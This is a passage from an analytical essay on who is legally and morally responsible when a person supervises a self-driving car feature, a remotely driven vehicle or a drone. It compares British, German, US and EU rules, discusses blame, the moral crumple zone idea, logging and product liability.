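The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has a separate role, the "user-in-charge", for a person in a car that is driving itself. They aren't responsible for the driving while the car drives itself, but must be fit and qualified to drive because they may have to take over. The Law Commission's 2022 definition requires the user-in-charge to be in the vehicle and in position to operate the controls, and the Act, which grew out of the same project, appears to keep this requirement.

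A Summon supervisor wouldn't become a user-in-charge by moving into the driver's seat either. Under the Law Commission's recommendations, a car counts as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally with nobody monitoring it. A car that relies on someone to spot bollards doesn't qualify, so the person watching it is still a driver with all of a driver's duties.

### Germany's remote driving regulation

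Germany has a dedicated law for remote driving, the *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge*, published in the federal law gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt) in July 2025. Under it, the person outside the vehicle is its driver for as long as they control it or are required to control it. Someone who should be driving therefore remains the driver even if they look away or leave the controls.

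The driver must be an employee of the vehicle's keeper, be at least 21 years old, and have held the right licence for three consecutive years. They must work from a control station in Germany. The Federal Motor Transport Authority must approve the vehicle, and the relevant state authority must approve its operating area.

Drivers also need training that covers the causes and effects of latency, how to compensate for it, faults in the video, and situation awareness. People with severe hearing loss are not allowed to do the job, and drivers must be able to make out the relevant information on the screen. These requirements address many of the problems researchers have found in remote driving, which a Summon owner also faces, with no training beyond the manual.

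The regulation also defines "Fahrtverzug", or travel delay, as the distance in metres that the vehicle covers without the driver's control because of latency in the data connection. The term is useful because a distance is easier to picture than a delay in milliseconds.

The keeper must also pay attention to what happens after approval. An independent research project must evaluate the effects on traffic and the remote driver, with annual interim reports and a final report after 36 months.

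According to CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*, the remote-driving regulation took effect on 1 December 2025 as a five-year trial. The ministry's earlier draft, *Road Traffic Remote Control Regulation* (2024), allowed one five-year extension and assumed that private citizens would not be keepers of remotely driven vehicles during the trial.

An ordinary owner with a phone could hardly meet these conditions, since they have no control station and are not their own employee. The regulation therefore doesn't allow private owners to summon their cars from long range on German roads. Parking by phone from within a few metres falls under the separate UN rules, which also call the person a driver.

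### What Level 2 means for duties in the United States

In the United States, the states decide who needs a driving licence and who counts as the driver, while NHTSA regulates the vehicles. Tesla's Level 2 label indicates that the user has to supervise. This can determine which laws apply, although the label alone doesn't make anyone a driver.

California's rules on autonomous vehicles, for example, cover only technology that can drive without active control or monitoring by a person. Tesla says that Summon needs continual monitoring, so it seems to fall outside those rules and their permit requirements. In that case, ordinary traffic law applies. State laws commonly define a driver as someone who drives a vehicle or is in actual physical control of it. A Summon supervisor probably qualifies because the car moves only while they hold the button. But they can't steer, so a court could have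 the same difficulty as with "proper control" in Britain, and states may reach different answers.

A manufacturer can avoid the rules for autonomous vehicles and leave the customer with the duty to watch by designing a feature as Level 2 and describing it that way. The label doesn't protect the manufacturer from a defect investigation, though, as NHTSA's investigation of Summon showed.

### Crashes outside the federal reporting order

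The Level 2 label also puts Summon under NHTSA's standing order on crash reports, but only for crashes on publicly accessible roads. Tesla tells owners to use Summon on private property. A crash into the owner's garage, for example, falls outside the order.

A shopping centre's car park is less clear, because it is private land that anybody can drive into, and "publicly accessible" does not mean publicly owned. NHTSA noted that Tesla had reported no Summon crashes under the order, but did not say that it should have. The agency also planned to examine what restrictions Tesla had built in for public roads, since owners may ignore an instruction to stay on private property.

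The crashes' low severity is probably a bigger reason for the missing reports. For Level 2 systems, the order covers only more serious crashes, such as those in which an airbag deploys or someone needs hospital treatment. None of the 97 Summon crashes that NHTSA eventually counted involved an injury or an airbag deployment, so most would probably have gone unreported even on a public street.

This is a reasonable way to limit how many reports of scraped bumpers the agency receives. It also means the agency collects almost no data under the order on how well people supervise summoned cars, because a scraped bumper is the typical result when a supervisor fails to stop one.

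### The remote pilot's duties

American drone law is much more definite about the person on the ground. Part 107, the rule for certified drone pilots, requires each flight to have a "remote pilot in command", designated before or during the flight. eCFR's *§ 107.19 Remote pilot in command* makes this person "directly responsible for" the drone's operation and gives them final authority over it.

A pilot who hands the phone to a friend is still the pilot in law and is still responsible. The friend must also be able to see the drone without a camera or binoculars, because *14 C.F.R. § 107.31* applies the line of sight rule to whoever is working the controls. The pilot also remains responsible while the software flies the drone.

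The pilot must also ensure that the drone will pose no undue hazard if they lose control of it "for any reason", according to Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.19 Remote pilot in command*. That includes a lost link, so the pilot has to meet this duty before the link drops, for example when setting the return height.

I think this is the most realistic duty in any of these rules, because it asks the pilot to act while they still can.

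Under Part 107, the pilot must also report an accident to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within ten days if it causes a serious injury or more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. Repairing a bumper can easily cost more than that, so a pilot whose drone damaged a parked car could have to file a federal report, while someone whose summoned Tesla did the same would not.

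### The proposed rule for flights beyond line of sight

Companies that deliver parcels by drone across a city currently need waivers from the rule that the pilot must be able to see the drone. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, which would make flights beyond line of sight routine and give most of the responsibility to the organisation.

Under the proposal, the organisation would need the FAA's approval for the area where it flies, and would have to plan for lost communications. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, lower-risk operations would need a permit. Larger or riskier ones would need a certificate, which involves a closer review, a training programme and a formal system for managing safety.

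Two people would share the remote pilot's work. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and for making sure staff were properly trained. A flight coordinator would oversee the drones directly and intervene if necessary. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* quotes the proposal as making the operations supervisor "directly responsible", the same words that Part 107 uses for the remote pilot. But the supervisor may be responsible for a whole fleet and need not watch any particular drone.

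Neither person would need a pilot's certificate. A certified pilot flying a small camera drone within sight would therefore need a qualification that the coordinator of a much heavier drone would not. Some drones under Part 108 could weigh up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg), including their load. The FAA would put more of the safety checks into the organisation, the aircraft and automated services that keep drones apart. Commercial UAV News' *The Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Part 108 Is Finally Here* describes this as a shift from individual certification to organisational accountability.

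According to DLA Piper (2025), coordinators would give high-level commands through automated systems instead of flying the drones directly, and commenters objected that this removes human intervention as a safety backstop. Their objection is reasonable when the software makes a mistake that a skilled pilot could see and correct. But a pilot miles away watching a map, as at Hoffman Island, is a weak backstop. Requiring a pilot would help only if that pilot had the information and time to act.

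The proposal would also change the right-of-way rules. Drones would yield to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position by radio. Crewed aircraft that don't broadcast it would have to yield to drones in some circumstances, though not near airports or over the most densely populated areas (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The crew would then have to see the drone in time to avoid it, which the co-pilot at Hoffman Island did not do.

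Organisations would have much wider reporting duties than a Summon owner or even a Part 107 pilot. They would have to report losses of control or communication, unplanned landings and property damage above $500, and record every flight, including the names of the people assigned to it. With these records the FAA could count near misses as well as crashes, which NHTSA couldn't do from complaints about Summon.

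Part 108 is not yet law. The FAA sent the final version for White House review on 10 July 2026, and Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, noted that its contents were not public. According to Ryan, the rule was still under review on 3 December, four days before Congress's deadline. The FAA had missed its deadline for the proposal by almost a year. In January it had also reopened comments on how aircraft broadcast their position and who must yield, so those parts may have changed. Until a final rule takes effect, the remote pilot still has personal duties under Part 107.

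### The European Union's drone rule

EU law divides responsibility between an operator, which can be a company or an individual, and a remote pilot. Its definition of a remote pilot explicitly includes someone who monitors an automatic flight and can still change the drone's course. This definition fits a person watching a drone follow a cyclist better than the American wording does.

For low-risk flights, the pilot must normally keep the drone in sight, except when an observer helps or the drone is following the pilot at close range. Riskier flights, including most beyond line of sight, need an authorisation, and the operator must show how it will control the risks.

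### Legal roles compared

The table lists the main roles. For Summon, the position comes from Tesla's instructions, and the legal role is the one that probably applies under ordinary state law.

| Jurisdiction | Machine | Legal role | Required position | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | Car parking by phone | Driver | Outside the car, within 6 m | Monitor and control the car |
| Britain | Car parking by phone | Driver | Within 6 m to use the phone exception | A driver's normal duties |
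| Britain | Self-driving car with a user-in-charge | User-in-charge | In the car, able to reach the controls | Be fit to take over |
| Germany | Remotely driven vehicle | Driver employed by the keeper | At a control station in Germany | Drive the vehicle |
| United States | Car using Summon | Probably driver | Within about 85 m to start, with a clear view recommended | Watch the car and stop it |
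| United States | Drone under Part 107 | Remote pilot in command | Where they can see the drone unaided | Answer for the whole flight |
| United States | Drone under the proposed Part 108 | Operations supervisor | No need to see the drone | Answer for overall safety |
| United States | Drone under the proposed Part 108 | Flight coordinator | No need to see the drone | Oversee flights and intervene |
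| European Union | Drone on a low-risk flight | Remote pilot | Normally within sight of the drone | Fly or monitor it, ready to change its course |

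## Who is to blame when the supervisor could not see or act in time

A person can be the driver or pilot in law and still not deserve blame for a crash. The argument for excusing supervisors goes like this:

- A person is to blame for a harm only if they could have known about the danger and could have prevented it.
- Someone who supervises a machine through a phone often lacks one of these abilities, or both.
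- So the supervisor is not to blame, and the blame belongs to whoever designed the arrangement.

The first premise is common in moral philosophy. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, apply it to people who oversee autonomous drones. On their account, an overseer is responsible for a crash only if they caused or contributed to it, and understood why it was happening and how to prevent it.

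A supervisor who never looks at the phone doesn't know about the danger, but only because they didn't look. It is fairer to judge supervisors by what a careful person in the same place, with the same equipment, would have known than by what they actually knew. The two supervisors whose Teslas drove off with snow on their cameras may deserve some blame by that test, because the app was showing the blocked picture.

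The second premise is true of some crashes but not others. At 5 km/h, nobody could have stopped the car before it hit the bollard, but ordinary attention would probably have prevented the crash into the gate arm.

Faas and colleagues tested how much choice people need before they feel responsible. They had 274 people watch ten short videos from a simulated delivery drone that kept getting into difficulty. Each time, participants had up to seven seconds to choose what the drone should do. Some could pick from six actions, while for others the software greyed out all but four, two or one. The last flight ended in a crash whatever they chose. People with only one action available felt less responsible than everyone else, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

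A Summon supervisor also has two options, to hold the button or let go. That is a real choice if the car has room to stop. If it hasn't, letting go changes nothing, and the supervisor has what Faas and colleagues call a pseudo-choice. (The experiment measured feelings, of course, and people can feel guilty about things they couldn't help.)

The last step of the argument skips two conditions. Even if the supervisor is excused, the designer is to blame only if it knew of the danger and could have reduced it. Tesla meets both conditions for low obstacles, since its manual warns about them and the company could have made the car leave its bay more slowly. Other accidents may be nobody's fault.

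### The Los Angeles drone collision

The main reply to the argument is that the supervisor chose to start the machine, or to send it out of sight. Similarly, we blame drunk drivers for driving drunk, even if they were unable to brake in time.

On 9 January 2025, while the Palisades Fire was burning in Los Angeles, a man launched a drone from a parking structure in Santa Monica to look at the damage. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office (*Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone*, 2025), he flew it at least 2,500 metres towards the fire and lost sight of it. The FAA had temporarily banned drones near the fires.

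The drone hit a Super Scooper, a firefighting aircraft from Quebec with two people on board, and made a hole about 3 by 6 inches (8 by 15 cm) in its left wing. DroneXL (2025) reports that the drone's pilot had lost control after the signal failed and learned of the collision from the news. His lawyer said he had assumed the drone had "petered out or hit a tree".

He pleaded guilty to unsafe operation of an unmanned aircraft. The judge sentenced him to 14 days in prison, 30 days of home detention and 150 hours of community service. KESQ's *Man who crashed drone into Super Scooper during Palisades Fire* (2025) reports that he also had to pay about $156,000. Courthouse News' *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (2025) lists a $9,500 fine and $147,000 in restitution, which covered repairs to the plane and the rent Los Angeles County paid for it while it was grounded. The judge said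 that the collision could have brought the plane down and that a prison sentence was necessary to deter others.

At the moment of impact, this pilot probably met neither condition for blame. He couldn't see the aircraft, and if he had lost the signal, he couldn't steer away from the aircraft either. But he had put himself in that position, and the danger was easy to foresee because firefighting aircraft fly near fires. The NTSB traced the Hoffman Island collision to the same kind of decision.

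The size of the repair bill depended more on luck. If the drone had missed the wing by ten metres, the flight would have been just as reckless, but there would have been nothing to repair. It makes sense to base blame on the choice to fly and compensation on the damage.

The reply is weaker against someone using Summon. Choosing to start the machine can't be enough for blame, because every driver in an accident chose to set off. A more useful condition, from Porter's thesis on moral responsibility for autonomous systems, is that people who delegate a task to a machine are blameworthy if their purpose did not justify the risk.

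Curiosity about fire damage did not justify endangering a firefighting crew. Fetching a car across an empty car park in full view probably justifies a small chance of a scraped bumper. Fetching it while the supervisor is indoors is harder to justify, since a child could be walking behind the car and the supervisor gains only a shorter walk. Porter also argues that different people share the responsibility, so a supervisor's bad decision doesn't excuse the company that made that decision easy.

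### The Law Commission's defence for remote drivers

The Law Commission's 2023 advice separates a remote driver's own mistakes from faults outside their control. Remote drivers would be responsible for how they drive, and for driving drunk, like any other driver. But they would have a defence if a competent and careful remote driver in the same circumstances would not have known about the problem or would not have avoided the offence.

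"The same circumstances" would include a weak signal or a badly designed workstation. The Law Commission chose "would" over "could" so that courts would not expect drivers to do what only the very best might manage. A driver who overlooked a clear alert on the screen could not rely on the defence by pleading ignorance.

One of its examples is a remotely driven vehicle that loses its connection on a left-hand bend. Software meant to reduce the risk takes the vehicle over the white line. The connection returns, but another vehicle hits the remotely driven one before the driver can steer back. On the face of it, the driver is guilty of dangerous driving, but a careful driver could have done no better, so the defence should apply. The driver would have to produce enough evidence to raise the defence, and the prosecution would then have to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

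Only people who drive beyond line of sight for a licensed organisation would get this defence. A private owner using Summon or remote parking would face the ordinary standard, which one judge called "impersonal and universal". That standard makes no allowance for inexperience, so never having had to stop the car before would not excuse a first-time user.

Courts sometimes allow for equipment failure. One court quashed the careless driving conviction of a man who hit an unlit vehicle on the hard shoulder of a motorway after his own lights failed. An owner whose phone connection failed could make a similar argument.

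A trained professional would get more protection than a car owner with a phone because an employee can't choose the workstation or the network, and the regulator can still investigate and punish the employer if the defence succeeds. The owner can usually walk over to the car, but this doesn't justify less protection when the owner is already standing in a sensible place and the fault lies in the car or the app.

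### Paying the victim

Someone whose car is damaged in a remote driving crash needs compensation more than a verdict on who was at fault. The remote driver, the employer, the network provider and the software company could all blame each other, and a victim who sued the wrong one might have to pay its legal costs.

The Law Commission wants licensed organisations to carry no-fault insurance, modelled on Britain's law for self-driving cars. The insurer would pay the victim first and could then claim from whoever was responsible. Cover would be unlimited for injuries and, for damage to other people's property, would go up to the statutory limit, which was £1.2 million in 2023.

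The existing law for self-driving cars also includes a version of the "chose to start it" reply. If the accident happened wholly because the person in charge negligently let the car begin driving itself at an inappropriate time, the insurer owes that person nothing, though it still pays an innocent third party.

This scheme would not cover cars driven from within line of sight, so the victim of a remote parking accident would normally claim against the driver's ordinary insurance. That works well if the driver was careless. If the driver took all reasonable care and the car had a hidden defect, the victim may have to claim against the manufacturer. In practice insurers often pay anyway, because hidden defects are hard to prove, but some groups the Law Commission consulted worried that insurers might stop doing so.

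### What a log has to show

To tell a supervisor's mistake from a fault beyond their control, an investigator needs to know what the phone showed, what the person did and when the car responded. For a summoned car, a useful log would contain:

- the pictures and alerts as they appeared on the phone, with times
- when the thumb left the button, according to the phone
- when the car received the release signal and when it began to slow down
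- what obstacles the software had detected
- how far the phone was from the car.

Suppose the car reverses at 2 km/h and hits the bollard after 1.8 seconds. If the phone recorded a release at 1.0 seconds but the car received it at 1.9, the supervisor reacted in time but the connection was too slow. With a normal delay of 0.3 seconds, the car would have stopped about 23 cm short. If the phone recorded the release at 2.5 seconds, the supervisor let go only after the impact, and the next question is whether the phone had shown them the bollard.

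A log kept only in the car would not be enough to tell these cases apart. It would record when the release arrived, so the network's delay would be counted as the supervisor's. It might also contain a sharp picture of the bollard that reached the phone late or that the app never displayed.

The log also has to go back far enough. The Law Commission notes that American crash recorders keep the 5 seconds before a crash, while NHTSA research found that investigators would need 20 seconds to understand 90% of accidents. A group advising UN regulators wanted 30 seconds before the collision and 10 afterwards. Five seconds would cover the whole journey to the bollard but could miss the moments before the car set off, when the supervisor might have checked the camera views. Since a Summon session can't exceed seven and a half minutes, Tesla could keep the log of the whole session.

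Someone other than the manufacturer also needs access to the data. The Model X owner, for example, said Tesla wouldn't put its findings in writing. The Law Commission would require licensed organisations to keep basic data for at least 39 months and share it with insurers when a claim depends on it. The insurer Allianz wanted an independent body to hold the data, partly because drivers might fear that a company would hide a system fault.

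Even a complete log can't show where the supervisor was looking, but it can show whether looking would have helped.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator can similarly protect a technology's reputation by absorbing the blame when the whole system fails, despite having had little control over it.

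One of Elish's main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish points out that managers had ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters, and that the operators made wrong decisions because they had wrong information.

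The other is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose and the plane stalled. When the nose was very high, the stall warning stopped because the computer rejected the readings. Lowering the nose, the correct response, set the warning off again. American coverage focused on the pilots, although Airbus had already begun replacing sensors of that type.

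Public opinion about partly automated cars follows the same pattern. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, gave 250 people a story in which a car suddenly asks its driver to take over and the driver fails to prevent a crash. Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less able to intervene, but did not therefore shift blame to the car or its maker. On a 100-point scale, they rated the car about 65 points less responsible than the driver, and the manufacturer about 56 points less.

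It is reasonable to blame someone who chose to read the news while supervising, because that choice made them less able to act. But participants put about as much blame on drivers whose minds had merely wandered, which happens to nearly everyone who watches a reliable machine for long enough.

Summon has some features of a crumple zone. Holding down the button is poor evidence that the supervisor is watching, but after a crash it makes it easy to say that they were in charge. Elish describes a similar 2015 proposal by Tesla to have drivers approve each automatic lane change with the turn signal.

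Elish herself gives the Therac-25 as a counterexample to her claim. This radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and the press blamed the computer, partly because investigators had found the manufacturer at fault before the story came out. She also limits her claim to public perceptions of blame and does not analyse legal liability.

A second objection is that an operator in a bad system can still do something wrong. In the fatal Uber crash of 2018, the software misclassified the pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. The safety driver had been looking down. *What's my role?* (2024) concludes that she was blameworthy for failing to watch the road, and also holds Uber responsible for its poor safety culture. Both judgements can be true, since there is no fixed amount of blame to divide between them.

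AIhub published a different criticism, that Elish looks only at what happens after a failure. Operators also prevent many failures, but the machine gets the credit for being reliable. NHTSA's low incident rate for Summon has the same problem, because it doesn't separate the machine's reliability from its operators' interventions.

Summon owners also have more choice than Elish's operators, because they can move to a better place to stand, while the pilots of Flight 447 could not leave the plane. The public doesn't always take the maker's side, either. Many people who shared the early Summon videos were mocking Tesla.

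### Warnings and product liability

Makers often try to settle who is to blame in advance by telling users that an app is only advisory or that the user remains responsible. Beckers and colleagues note that car makers assign liability to the driver in their terms of use. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes the same practice with medical chatbots, where the provider disclaims responsibility for any harm and a nurse gets the blame for not catching bad advice.

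A warning can fairly shift some blame to the user if the user can act on it. Tesla's warning about very low objects is useful because an owner can look for bollards before starting. An instruction to watch continually is much less useful to someone who can't see the ground behind the car. A specific warning also shows that the maker knew about the weakness, which strengthens the case for fixing it.

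Calling an app "advisory" is a weak excuse when people have good reason to rely on it. The Hoffman Island pilot took the lack of a warning to mean that he could fly, but DJI had switched the warnings off.

Under product liability law, a company can be made to pay for harm caused by a defective product even if nobody there was careless. The European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), a directive replacing rules from 1985, makes clear that software counts as a product, so a parking app can be defective just as a brake can. Under the directive, a product remains within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can send it updates.

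Manufacturers would not be liable when the internet service itself fails, but a product that relies on a connection and becomes unsafe without it could be defective. This is close to the Law Commission's distinction, and it is sensible because a car maker can't keep a phone network running but can design the car to stop when the signal is lost.

According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), the EU's product liability directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so it will do little to help people hit by cars already on the road. It also compensates only individuals, so the owner of a scraped private car could claim, but a shopping centre with a bent bollard or the owner of a firefighting aircraft could not. The victim would still have to show that the car was defective, and a car that fails to detect one low post in ten thousand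 may be as safe as people are entitled to expect.

### Blame for hitting the bollard

In the bollard example, the person in the driver's seat has the weakest excuse at 2 km/h. They can check the mirrors and the rear camera before setting off, and they have time to brake. If they don't, they deserve much of the blame. The manufacturer deserves some too if it knew that the software often missed low posts and did little about it.

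The supervisor 3 metres away also has time to stop the car at that speed, but only if they stand where they can see the bollard. If they stayed at the front of the car, it is fair to ask why they didn't walk round it first. If they walked round, stood at the side and let go promptly, but the release signal arrived late, they did everything a careful person would have done, and the fault lies with the connection or the design.

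The supervisor indoors may never see the bollard. The excuse that they didn't know is strongest here, but so is the reply to it, because they ignored Tesla's advice and started the car from a place where they couldn't check behind it. They are to blame for that decision, though not much if the worst likely result was a scratched bumper. Tesla shares the blame because it lets people summon a car they can't see.

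At 5 km/h none of the three can stop the car within a metre, so it would be unfair to blame them for reacting too slowly. They might still be to blame for not looking before they started the car. But the supervisor doesn't choose how fast the car leaves the bay, and whoever set that speed made the last metre impossible to supervise.
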